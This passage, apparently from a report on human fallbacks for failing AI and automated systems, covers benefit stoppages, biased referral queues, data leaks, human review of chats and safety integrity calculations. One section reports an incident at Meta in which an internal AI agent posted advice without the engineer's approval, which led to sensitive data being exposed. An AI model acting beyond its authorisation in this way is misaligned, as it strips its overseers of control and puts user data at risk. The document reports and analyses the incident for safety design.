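If 30% of the stops are wrong and the agency recovers half of what it overpays, the right-hand side is 0.7 × 0.5 ÷ 0.3, or about 1.2. Paying everyone is then justified if withholding a pound from a family in need is just slightly worse than losing one from the public budget, which is easy to accept. If only 2% of the stops are wrong, the figure rises to 24.5, and the case for paying everyone is much weaker. But an agency that has just discovered a fault can't credibly claim an error rate of 2%. Michigan's MiDAS turned out to be wrong in 85% of its fully automatic fraud findings.

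Continued payment can also harm claimants. Someone who wasn't entitled to the money may have to repay it, and repaying several months of payments is a serious burden for a poor household. An agency should therefore not recover what it overpaid through its own delay, unless the claimant deceived it. In some cases, the agency should stop payments at once. For example, if a thief has redirected them to another account, the agency should stop them and pay the claimant by another route.

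New applicants are harder to protect because they have no earlier payment to continue. An automatic interim payment for people who meet a few basic conditions would help, but it would also lead to more fraud.

Britain's tax authority, HMRC, had a similar failure in 2025, when it stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after travel records suggested that they had left the country permanently. The records often lacked the return journey, so parents who had been on holiday lost their payments and had to prove that they lived in Britain. The system matched data and was not AI, but an AI model with the same records could have made the same mistake. HMRC apologised and said it would in future give parents a month to respond before it suspended payments.

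A month's notice helps people who open the letter and can answer it. Those who can't contest a decision need their payments to continue until someone at the agency has checked the evidence, whether or not they reply. This also puts the cost of a slow queue on the agency, which can hire more staff, rather than on the claimant.

### Who ends up in the slower queue

A model's confidence tends to be lower for people who resemble few of its training examples. Referring low-confidence cases to human reviewers seems cautious, but it may make these people wait longer than everyone else.

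Suppose a benefits office uses a model to decide cases the same day when the model's confidence is above a threshold, and sends the others to staff, who take 20 working days. If the model refers 10% of applicants in the majority and 30% of recent migrants, the average delay is two working days for the majority and six for the migrants. Migrants wait three times as long on average, even though the same threshold applies to every applicant and staff may decide every referred case correctly. They may also have less money to live on while they wait.

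The opposite error, sending too few members of a group to a human, is harder to see. It can happen when a model is confidently wrong about that group. Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when image and text classifiers decline to answer if their confidence is low. Across five datasets, this raised average accuracy on the remaining cases but could widen the accuracy gap between groups. For some groups, accuracy fell as the model declined more cases, because the cases it kept included many confident mistakes. When the researchers used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group before declining any cases, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy for all groups.

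Sunny Rai and colleagues (2024) studied the Facebook posts of 868 people, half of them Black and half white, who had completed a depression questionnaire. Language models predicted depression reasonably well for the white participants but poorly for the Black participants, even when the researchers trained a model only on posts by Black people. Frequent use of "I" and "me", a familiar sign of depression, was associated with it only among the white participants. A crisis chatbot that relied on similar cues could miss Black users in distress more often than white users, and a rule requiring a human to respond to every alarm would not help the people it missed.

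Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to select which claims for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The department's own 2024 analysis, which the Public Law Project obtained and The Guardian reported that December, found statistically significant disparities in who was referred, by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The model referred claims for suspected fraud rather than uncertain output, but the effect of a referral is similar. The department defended the model by saying that a human always makes the final decision. That may prevent a wrongful refusal, but someone who applied for an advance because they had no money still has to wait for the check.

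Correcting the disparity is difficult. Amsterdam spent years trying to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, as Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described in 2025. An early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. The developers reweighted the training data, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project.

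A separate confidence threshold for each group might even out referral rates, but it could amount to unlawful discrimination, and the Amsterdam pilot suggests that the correction may not last. Agencies can more easily measure how the queue affects people, and they should publish, for each group they can lawfully identify, how often the system refers people in that group, how long they wait, and how often it is wrong about those it doesn't refer. To calculate the last figure, staff must check a random sample of the decisions the system made with high confidence.

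They can also make the wait less harmful. Staff can review applicants with no other income first, instead of working in order of arrival. If claimants' payments continue during the review, an unequal referral rate is still unfair, but nobody loses a home because a model's prediction was uncertain.

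## How confidential data changes the answer

When a system that handles confidential data fails and a human takes over, another person sees that data. For example, when a benefits office refers an uncertain claim to its staff, one of them reads the claimant's bank statements. The claimant may get a better decision, but one more person now knows how they spend their money.

When an AI system that handles confidential data fails, bringing in a person can itself disclose that data. This is easy to overlook because most discussion of AI and confidentiality concerns leaks, which need a different response because the danger is that a person will arrive too late. Suppose a bank's assistant answers customers' questions from their account records. If a fault makes it show one customer's records to another, every minute of delay exposes more people. But if it simply can't work out why a payment bounced,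 the customer's details stay private until the bank asks an employee to open the account.

### When the failure exposes the data

A program can copy many records before a person responds to an alarm. If a fault leaked 500 records a minute and a person cut the connection 20 minutes after the alarm, 10,000 records would leak in that time (500 × 20). An automatic cut-off that took three seconds would limit the leak to 25 records (500 × 3 ÷ 60).

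Both figures are correct only if the alarm goes off as soon as the leak starts. If detection takes *d* minutes and the response another *a* minutes, the loss is 500(*d* + *a*).

| Time before detection | Records lost if a person acts 20 minutes later | Records lost if a cut-off acts 3 seconds later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 25 |
| 10 minutes | 15,000 | 5,025 |
| 1 hour | 40,000 | 30,025 |

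The cut-off saves 9,975 records in every row. That is almost all of the potential loss if detection is immediate, but only a quarter of it if detection takes an hour. A bank with a fast cut-off and a slow detector should therefore spend any further money on the detector.

The case for cutting access before anyone has investigated also depends on how permanent the loss is. A bank can replace a card number, but nobody can take back a diagnosis or a home address once someone has read it. Even replaceable secrets can cause harm before they are replaced. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos entered about two million prompts into widely used AI services, each containing bait such as a unique web address or login details. Outsiders opened the addresses and used the logins, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

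Even three seconds can be too slow when a single document does all the harm. AI agents disclosed confidential company information in 87 of 100 simulated publishing tasks run by Cyberhaven, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026). Cyberhaven sells data security, so it has an interest in alarming results, and a simulated task may be easier to fail than a real one. But if an agent has permission to publish, a cut-off that starts after publication is little use. The safeguard has to hold the document back so that a person can check it without a time limit before it is published.

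### False alarms in a hospital

An automatic cut-off also blocks access to data when nothing is wrong. Suppose one alarm in 50 is genuine and staff need 20 minutes to check each alarm and restore access. The cut-off then causes 49 needless interruptions for every real leak it stops, a total of 16 hours and 20 minutes without the data. This is a nuisance if the data are closed loan files, but in an emergency department, doctors could be unable to look up allergies or current medicines during those hours.

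Some evidence suggests that tighter security can slow treatment. Sung Choi, Eric Johnson and Christoph Lehmann (2019) studied American hospitals in the three years after a data breach. The time it took to give patients an electrocardiogram, a basic heart test, rose by as much as 2.7 minutes. Deaths within 30 days of a heart attack rose by as much as 0.36 percentage points, or about one extra death per 280 heart attack patients. The researchers suspected that new security measures had slowed staff down. The study was observational and couldn't establish this, but it makes it hard to assume that blocking access is the cautious choice in a hospital.

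The simplest improvement is to cut off less access. A leak usually sends data out of the building, so the hospital can block exports and outside connections. The ward's screens can stay on because treatment mostly needs data inside the building. The hospital can also keep a read-only copy of essential records on a separate system. Neither measure helps if data is leaking through a staff account that has to stay open.

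For the remaining cases, many hospitals use emergency access, often called "break-glass" access. A doctor who is locked out of a record sees a warning, gives a reason, and gets that one record for a limited time. The system logs the access and notifies an auditor, who checks afterwards whether the reason was genuine. American health-privacy rules require hospitals to have some procedure for reaching necessary electronic records in an emergency.

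Emergency access relies on deterrence to prevent misuse. Deterrence works on employees who want to keep their jobs, but it does little against an intruder with a stolen password. An AI agent shouldn't be able to use emergency access at all, because nobody can discipline it afterwards.

The audit is the weak part in practice. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg (2006) examined the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on emergency access. Staff used it too often for it to be exceptional. The log was too large, and many of the recorded reasons too uninformative, for anyone to realistically search it for misuse. A hospital in this position should first widen the ordinary permissions of staff who routinely need the records, until emergency access is rare enough for someone to read every entry.

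### Two exposures in 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is an AI assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. Companies can set a rule that keeps it away from anything labelled confidential. In early 2026 a coding error caused Copilot to summarise emails with that label in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite the rule.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). The Stack is less sure what that date marks, and suggests an update may have broken the rule that day. Microsoft logged the fault on 3 February and began to deploy a patch within three hours. By 20 February the patch had reached most but not all of the affected systems, TechInformed reports.

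The harm may have been small. Microsoft told ITPro (*Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*) that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is plausible because the users had written the emails themselves. But Microsoft did not disclose how many customers or emails the fault affected, and did not answer when The Stack asked whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within organisations.

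The blocking rule was an automatic safeguard designed to fail closed, but it broke without raising an alarm. People noticed the failure, so the case counts against leaving confidentiality entirely to automatic controls. However, if the first reports did arrive on 21 January, the human response was slow, because the fault was not logged until 13 days later.

Office365ITPros tested the rule by sending a message about a fictitious "Project Bunny", labelling it confidential, and asking Copilot about the project. Copilot refused to disclose the contents because the fix had arrived by then. A program could repeat this test every hour and switch Copilot off if it disclosed the dummy message. This would catch failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, without anyone having to read a real email.

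Disabling an AI assistant is also quicker than repairing it. A company worried about the bug could have switched the assistant off without waiting for Microsoft's patch. The European Parliament reportedly took a similar precaution when it blocked built-in AI features on staff devices (Willing, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*).

The other incident happened inside Meta in March 2026. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its advice on the forum without the engineer's approval, as The Information first reported. An employee followed the advice, which gave unauthorised staff access to systems containing sensitive company and user data.

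The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, and slightly more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, the company said no user data was mishandled, and a source said there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. In its internal report, Meta also mentioned other contributing problems but did not specify them. The press accounts do not explain how Meta noticed the exposure or whether a person or a program ended it.

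The exposure happened after a human carried out the agent's advice, even though the agent's post was labeled as AI-generated. Nik Kairinos, who runs an AI safety company, told ITPro that the agent needed no privileged access, only somebody who trusted its output. An automatic check might have prevented the exposure by requiring a second engineer's approval before sensitive data was opened to a large new group. Access that expired after a few minutes unless somebody renewed it might also have prevented it.

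Outsiders also found a leak at Meta in October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links* (2026) reports that security researchers found more than 6,800 sharing links from Meta's Muse assistant in public records of internet addresses. Some of the links exposed sensitive data, and Meta paused the sharing feature. The researchers could report the links but could not switch the feature off. A company that expects such reports needs someone on duty who can switch a feature off based on a report alone, before anyone has found the cause.

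### When the fallback is a reader

When a system fails at a task and a person takes over, that person usually has to read what the system was working on, even though the failure itself leaked nothing. Technology companies learned in 2019 that users can react very badly to this.

That July, the Guardian revealed that Apple paid contractors to listen to recordings from its voice assistant, Siri, and grade its performance, including whether the user had activated it deliberately. The contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and people having sex, according to MIT Technology Review. Scientific American's *Is Your Tech Listening?* reports the whistleblower's claim that Siri often activated by accident, sometimes at the sound of a zip. To check for these accidental activations, Apple had contractors listen to people who had never meant to speak to Siri.

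Apple and Google both suspended human listening within days (Harding, 2019, *Apple and Google Suspend Listening to Audio Recorded by Virtual Assistants*). Apple said in *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) that it would change the programme, and it later asked users to opt in. Human review was common in the industry. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon had thousands of people reviewing clips from its assistant Alexa, and describes contractors reading conversations with Meta's chatbot that included selfies and explicit photos.

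The people listening to Apple's users were doing quality control and couldn't help them, so the episode doesn't show that users would object to a person who could. The main complaint was that Apple had never explicitly told users that people might listen. A company that added a human fallback without telling users would deserve the same complaint, however useful the fallback was.

Companies are now more open about how they handle access to consumer chats. OpenAI, Google (*Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026) and Anthropic (*I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*) all describe their practices.

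| | Reasons for human access | Main protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse and security incidents, support and troubleshooting, legal matters, improving models | Only staff and contractors who need access get it, and OpenAI logs every access | Users can opt out only of the last reason |
| Google | Improving services, safety, user feedback | Google unlinks chats from accounts before sending them to outside contractors | Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history |
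| Anthropic | Improving models, if the user allows it | Anthropic unlinks chats from the user's ID before any review and uses tools to filter or obscure sensitive data | Anthropic may still use chats that its safety software flags |

OpenAI's troubleshooting clause comes closest to a human fallback, but it only permits staff to look and doesn't promise that anyone will. All three companies also urge users to be careful about entering sensitive information. That is sensible advice for passwords, but someone asking about a lump or a violent partner can't ask the question without sharing sensitive information.

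The EU's GDPR gives people a right to human intervention, but it also limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for the purpose. PANELFIT, a set of guidelines on data protection in research and technology, treats this right as a fallback plan that designers should build in from the start, and recommends considering such a plan even where the law doesn't explicitly demand it. The right and the limit are fairly compatible because the right belongs to the person the data describe, who can decide whether a second opinion is worth letting another person read their data.

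China's rules for companion chatbots create a harder conflict between confidentiality and human intervention. Article 16 of the final measures from the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other bodies prohibits providers from passing users' conversations to third parties unless a law provides for it or the user explicitly agrees. A provider might therefore need the user's agreement before bringing in an outside counselling service to take over, when the user is least able to consider the request.

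### Letting a person help without showing them everything

Redaction removes names, addresses and similar details before a reviewer sees the file. It suits failures where identity doesn't matter, such as a model misreading a scanned payslip. But it has to catch every mention. If a redaction program catches 99% of names and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all 20 names in a file is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%, so nearly one such file in five would still contain a name.

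A file can identify someone even if it contains no names. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with each user's name replaced by a number, and New York Times reporters soon used one user's searches to identify her as a widow in Georgia. Long chats with an AI assistant probably reveal more than searches do. Redacting them thoroughly enough to prevent identification could remove the facts the reviewer needs.

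The office can instead give the case to someone who is already entitled to see it. If software fails to interpret a scan, the patient's own radiologist can read it without anyone new learning of the illness. This is often the best choice, but such people are few and busy, so the wait may be longer. They may also have made the original mistake or be the subject of the complaint. Some people would also rather tell a stranger. An employee who asks the company's assistant about treatment for addiction may dread a reply from a colleague in human resources, even one who is entitled to see the question.

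A company respects such preferences better by asking for consent when the system hands over to a person than by including a line in the terms of service. The request should specify who will read which data and how long the company will keep it. Google's current practice shows how broad a handover can be. When a user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback about an answer, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps. A user who complains about a recipe could therefore also send Google the questions they asked about a divorce that morning.

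Even a narrow request for confidential data puts pressure on people to consent. An applicant who needs a loan may agree to almost anything, and an unconscious patient can't agree. The file may also contain other people's private information, such as an email from a friend who has no say in its use. Consent means most when people who refuse still have a tolerable alternative, such as a simpler program or no answer.

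The reviewer often needs to see only the disputed part of a file. If an applicant says that the bank's model misread their salary, an underwriter can compare the payslip with the figure the model extracted, without opening the rest of the file. This reveals very little confidential data, but it works only when somebody knows where the failure is, and nobody does when the failure is silent. If the failed system chooses which part to show, it may leave out the page that would expose its error, and the review loses the independence that was the reason for involving a person. The reviewer should therefore be able to request more documents, one at a time, with each request and its reason recorded.

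The bank can combine these measures. It could show the disputed payslip to the underwriter who already handles the account, and ask the applicant before anyone else opens the file. But each step takes time, so an applicant with a deadline may prefer to show everything to whoever can answer today.

### Which rule fits a leak, and which fits a failed task

When confidential data leaks, the human-first rule does less harm than usual, because it allows a system to pause, and cutting off access counts as pausing. The problem comes seconds later, when a program could also cancel stolen passwords, disable sharing links and switch a hospital ward to its backup copy, but the rule would make those steps wait for a person.

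The human-restart rule allows these steps and still requires a person to decide when normal access returns. It suits leaks because an alarm can stop while the fault remains, and restoring access too early exposes more records. The rule can also include a narrow exception for emergencies, in which a doctor reopens one record for one patient. Investigators should work from logs of which records left the system and open the records only if the logs are not enough, because opening them exposes the same people's data again.

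When a system fails at a task, the human-available rule works better than a human-first rule. A user who asks a chatbot about a sexually transmitted infection and gets nonsense may prefer to close the window, and a human-first rule would give them no help until somebody had read the question. They should be able to get a person if they want one and otherwise keep the conversation private.

That choice isn't enough for everyone. When an agency is about to stop a family's income, somebody should check the evidence whether or not the family asks, and the agency's caseworkers are usually entitled to see it already. When a flagged chat suggests that a life is in danger, a trained reviewer may have to read it without asking the user. The company should tell users in advance that this could happen. The reviewer should see only the flagged messages and enough of the surrounding conversation to judge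 whether the danger is real, which is usually much less than the whole history.

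## How to set the required level of safety

Requiring a fallback achieves little unless somebody also decides how reliable it must be. A fallback that works nine times in ten may be good enough for a system that fails once in a century, but far too unreliable for one that fails every week. The required safety level sets how often a safeguard may fail, given how bad and how frequent the danger is. Engineers, carmakers, security officials and data protection authorities all had ways of grading safeguards or dangers before the current generation of AI.

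### Four grading schemes

The engineers' scheme comes from IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard for electronic safety equipment. It grades safeguards by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For equipment that acts only when something goes wrong, such as an emergency shut-off valve, the level usually depends on the average probability that it fails when needed. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) lists the range of probabilities for each level.

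| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

These levels grade the safeguard, so someone still has to work out which level each danger requires. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the standard's next edition, doesn't set a level for any safety function or prescribe a method for finding one.

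Carmakers use the ISO 26262 standard. ISO is now revising the 2018 edition. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from no injuries (S0) to life-threatening or fatal ones (S3). Exposure (E0 to E4) is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. Controllability (C0 to C3) is how many drivers could still avoid the harm. Together the ratings give a grade from A to D, the strictest, or no special requirement. A fault that could kill (S3), in a situation cars are in very often (E4), gets D if fewer than 90% of drivers could avoid the harm (C3), C if at least 90% could (C2), and B if at least 99% could (C1).

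Controllability therefore lets the carmaker use less reliable electronics when more drivers could prevent an accident if the electronics failed. This allowance is reasonable if the driver is already steering, but much too generous if the driver has been reading for an hour. It can't apply to a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel.

US federal agencies use FIPS 199, a standard from 2004, to rate how much harm a breach of information security could do. They separately rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether the data are correct) and availability. The rating is low if the effect would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the whole system gets the highest of its three ratings.

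Combining the ratings into one overall level can hide conflicts between them. A hospital's records might rate high for both confidentiality and availability, which conflict whenever an automatic cut-off stops a leak by locking doctors out. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) handles this better by analysing how much protection an AI application needs separately for fairness, human control, transparency, reliability, safety and data protection, and combining the results only at the end.

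Under the GDPR, an organisation must carry out a formal impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is likely to create a high risk. Guidelines issued by the EU's data protection authorities in 2017 list nine criteria for judging that risk, including sensitive data, vulnerable people, scoring, automated decisions with significant effects, and new technology. Processing that meets two usually requires an assessment. A model that decides disability benefits from medical records would meet at least four. The guidelines count employees as vulnerable, along with children and patients, because people who depend on an organisation can't easily refuse to give it their data.

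Sensitive data and vulnerable people count towards high risk. Meeting the criteria creates a duty to investigate, but the criteria don't set a numerical level of safety or specify whether a person or a program should act when the processing goes wrong.

### What the newer standards on AI add

IEC 61508 was developed for software that engineers can check against a full specification, which a model that learns from examples doesn't have. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI into three classes by how well existing methods work. Existing standards are enough for class I. Class II needs extra methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, nobody knew of adequate methods when the report came out. Deep learning models mostly fall into class II or III.

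The same document also grades how a company uses the AI. At level A1, the AI can make automated decisions inside a safety function. At level D, the AI has no part in the safety function and is isolated so that it can't affect that function. A class III model has no known route to approval at A1, but at D the ordinary safety methods apply. In practice, a designer with a class III model has to get the required reliability from the equipment around it. The report's suggestions include a backup without AI and a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within safe limits.

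The report warns that human oversight sometimes doesn't reduce the risk enough and can introduce new risks. It gives the example of a driver who can't see black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

The next edition of IEC 61508 adopts the three classes. The 2025 draft covers class I, class II only in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, and only the hardware that runs class III. Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. A draft of the worked examples for TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still open for comment in April 2026. Carmakers have had a separate document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), since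 December 2024.

### From tolerable harm to permitted failures

The basic calculation needs no AI standard. As Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains in a passage reprinted from IEC, the rate of harm equals the rate at which the safeguard has to act multiplied by the probability that it fails. Turned round, this gives the required level:

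permitted failure probability of the fallback = tolerable harmful events per year ÷ dangerous failures per year.

Suppose an AI system controls the chlorine dose at a waterworks, and twice a year it fails in a way that will send unsafe water to homes unless a fallback stops it. If the regulator tolerates unsafe water reaching homes 0.01 times a year, or once a century, the fallback's probability of failure can be at most 0.01 ÷ 2 = 0.005. This is 1 failure in 200 uses, which falls in level 2.

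If the works mainly supplies a dialysis clinic, the same event would harm patients far more, because dialysis exposes their blood to large volumes of treated water. If the regulator tolerates only 0.001 events a year, the permitted probability is 0.001 ÷ 2 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000, which is level 3.

If 500 waterworks install the same system and each has one event a century, the country can expect five events a year. A regulator should therefore set the tolerable number of events for everyone the system could affect and divide it among the sites.

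Writing the probability into a contract is also safer than writing in the level. The process industry's version of the standard, IEC 61511, classes any safeguard that has to act more than once a year as "high demand". Lundteigen and colleagues point out that engineers may grade such a safeguard either by its probability of failing when needed or by its dangerous failures per hour, and that the standard gives no guidance on which to choose. Divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, 0.01 events is about 0.0000011 an hour, which is level 1 on the hourly scale, while the stricter target is level 2. A supplier could therefore offer the clinic "level 2" and mean something ten times weaker than the clinic expected.

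A stricter target may also require a better design. In an example from Lundteigen and colleagues, a safety valve system that is allowed to fail 1 time in 200 needs a test about every 100 days to reveal hidden faults. If it is allowed to fail only 1 time in 2,000, the same equipment needs a test every ten days. They consider this unrealistic, partly because so many tests would wear the equipment out. A company that promises vulnerable people ten times more safety will probably need to improve its design, since testing the old one more often won't be enough.

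### Where the figure for people comes from

Suppose the only fallback at the waterworks is an operator who hears an alarm and closes a valve. The usual assumption is that a person fails 1 time in 10. In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)* (2026), the chemical plant safety consultants Bridges, Dowell and Massello give about this figure for diagnosing and responding to a critical alarm. They describe it as close to the best that companies achieve, with excellent control of factors such as fatigue, training and display layout.

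Britain's safety regulator, HSE, uses the same threshold. Under its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm that relies on an operator counts as a low-integrity safeguard if it cuts the risk by a factor of up to 10. A company that claims a larger reduction has to treat the alarm and the operator as a safety instrumented system and meet the stricter standard for such systems. HSE doesn't itself specify how reliable an operator is.

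In drills that Bridges and colleagues report from three companies, in the United States, Canada and Malaysia, operators responded correctly and in time all 98 times. Average response times ranged from about two to seven minutes depending on the alarm, and operators had at least ten. These results look much better than a failure rate of 1 in 10, but somebody handed each operator a card announcing the alarm, so the drills didn't test whether people would notice one. No alarm had more than 12 drills, and ten drills without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1 in 4.

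The consultants also offer a formula for estimating human error. It multiplies a best-case rate of 0.0008 by a practice factor of roughly (250 ÷ *n*)<sup>0.6</sup>, where *n* is how many times a year the operator performs or rehearses the response. Once a year gives an error rate of 0.022, and once a month gives 0.005. The slight fatigue they consider normal in the industry doubles the rate, and barely adequate time multiplies it by ten. A slightly tired operator with one drill a year and barely enough time would therefore fail about 44% of the time (0.022 × 2 × 10). The exact multipliers are partly judgement, but they make it clear that having somebody on duty does not guarantee a failure rate of 1 in 10.

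Two of the consultants' exclusions matter for AI. First, an operator whose mistake started the problem can't count as the safeguard against it, because whatever caused the mistake may persist. By the same reasoning, an official who approved a model's wrong decision is a poor choice to review it. Second, a person who must diagnose a novel fault doesn't count as a safeguard either. This is a problem for anyone who wants people in charge because they cope best with the unforeseen. People may still help in such cases, but they can't rehearse for a fault that nobody has imagined, so there is no success rate to put into the calculation.

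With the standard figure, the operator would fail to prevent 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 harmful events a year at the waterworks, or one every five years, which is 20 times what the regulator tolerates. The operator alone would be enough only if the AI failed dangerously no more than once in ten years, or once in a century for the dialysis clinic. Where holding still isn't safe, a human-first rule meets the required level of safety only if the AI system is already very reliable.

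### Two fallbacks and what they share

Suppose the works also has a valve that closes automatically when a sensor detects a wrong chlorine level, and the valve fails 1 time in 100. If the valve and the operator fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, leaving 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 events a year.

The valve's failures and the operator's probably aren't independent. A single faulty sensor could keep the valve open and the alarm silent. If 5% of the valve's failures also prevent the operator from acting, and the operator fails in a tenth of the other 95%, the result is 2 × 0.01 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.0029.

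| Fallback | Harmful events a year | Within 0.01? | Within 0.001? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 0.2 | No | No |
| Automatic valve alone | 0.02 | No | No |
| Both, independent | 0.002 | Yes | No |
| Both, 5% of the valve's failures shared | 0.0029 | Yes | No |

The combination is good enough for ordinary customers, and would stay so until about 44% of the valve's failures were shared. It isn't good enough for the clinic, and better training would help little. Even with an operator who never made a mistake, shared failures would cause 2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 events a year, exactly the limit. The works would do better to give the alarm its own sensor and power supply and to improve the valve. A valve that failed 1 time in 1,000 would bring the total down to 0.00029 events a year, even if 5% of its failures were still shared.

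Engineers have methods for estimating how often hardware failures share a cause, including one in an annex to part 6 of the current standard (IEC, 2010). This is harder to estimate for people. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) draws on years of reviewing such calculations for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory. The operator who responds to the alarm is often the one who was running the process, may rely on the same sensor, and has other things to do. Chambers found that companies often overstated how reliable their operators were. After the explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in 2005, British sites kept their operators but added an electromechanical safeguard as the last layer of protection.

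Chemical plants often give an operator the chance to act before an automatic shutdown. Bridges and colleagues recommend setting the alarm early enough for the operator to diagnose the problem, usually well before the shutdown would trigger. They want the operator to need no more than half the time available before the harm becomes unavoidable. One reason for the early alarm is that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid stopping the plant unnecessarily. If the operator does nothing, the plant still shuts down automatically. A human therefore usually acts first, without a rule that requires it.

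### Comparing who should act first

The calculation so far counts only the harm that occurs when a fallback fails. It leaves out the harm of acting wrongly, of waiting, and of letting another person see confidential data. To decide who goes first, a designer can add these up for each option:

expected loss = chance of a wrong act × its harm + harm per minute × delay + harm of disclosure.

In a second hypothetical, an AI system that adjusts the medication of a patient at home can't interpret the readings. A doctor on call could choose the dose, but would need 15 minutes and would have to read the patient's notes. A program could instead switch to a preset dose at once. The doctor chooses the wrong dose 2% of the time, and the preset dose is wrong 5% of the time.

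Let one unit be the harm of one minute's wait for an ordinary patient. A wrong dose causes 1,000 units of harm, and the disclosure causes 5. The expected harm is 2% × 1,000 + 1 × 15 + 5 = 40 units with the doctor and 5% × 1,000 = 50 units with the program, so the doctor should act first, though the order depends on the patient.

| Patient | Doctor first | Program first | Better first step |
|---|---|---|---|
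| Ordinary | 20 + 15 + 5 = 40 | 50 | Doctor |
| Each minute of delay costs 4 units | 20 + 60 + 5 = 85 | 50 | Program |
| Vulnerable: a wrong dose and delay both do twice the harm | 40 + 30 + 5 = 75 | 100 | Doctor |
| Vulnerable: only delay is worse, by three times | 20 + 45 + 5 = 70 | 50 | Program |

The patient in the third row has more to lose whatever goes wrong, which strengthens the case for having the doctor act. The patient in the fourth row can't wait, so the program should act first. Both patients are vulnerable, and even with the better option, each has a higher expected loss than the ordinary patient. That is a reason to require a more reliable safeguard, but vulnerability alone doesn't determine whether the doctor or the program should act.

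The break-even points are often more useful than the totals. For the ordinary patient, the doctor loses the advantage if the wait exceeds 25 minutes, which could easily happen on a night when many systems fail at once. The doctor also loses it if the patient minds the disclosure more than three times as much as assumed, as a patient might if their notes mention an abortion or a psychiatric illness. The program is also the better choice if a wrong preset dose does less than 800 units of harm, for instance because it is easy to reverse. In that case the designer might change the dose instead of arguing about who should choose it.

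The difference between 40 and 50 is small. The two options would tie if the doctor were wrong 3% of the time instead of 2%, and few hospitals know their doctors' error rate that precisely for this kind of decision. Either order is defensible when the totals are this close.

### When nobody knows the failure rate

Both calculations need failure rates, and for AI these are often guesses. Engineers can measure how quickly hardware wears out, but software fails because of design flaws, which cause the same failure whenever the same conditions recur. The draft of IEC 61508 says the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". It still lets a company claim a safety level if the company has met all of the standard's requirements, but this approach is hard to extend to models that nobody fully understands.

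According to the Bureau of Indian Standards document, engineers can use testing to calculate a confidence interval for an AI system's error rate but no hard upper bound, and the interval is valid only if the test data sufficiently resemble what the system will encounter in use. Nobody can be sure of that resemblance in advance. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes confirming the range of conditions in which a system can safely operate as "very challenging and an open research question".

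Silent failures add more to the event rate because they bypass the fallback. At the waterworks, 0.0029 events a year get past both the operator and the valve, but this figure counts only detected failures. One undetected dangerous AI failure every ten years would add 0.1 events a year, about 34 times as many. Any failure probability for a fallback should therefore include the chance that nothing triggers it. For a drifting credit model like the one Shelby describes, that chance may make up most of the total.

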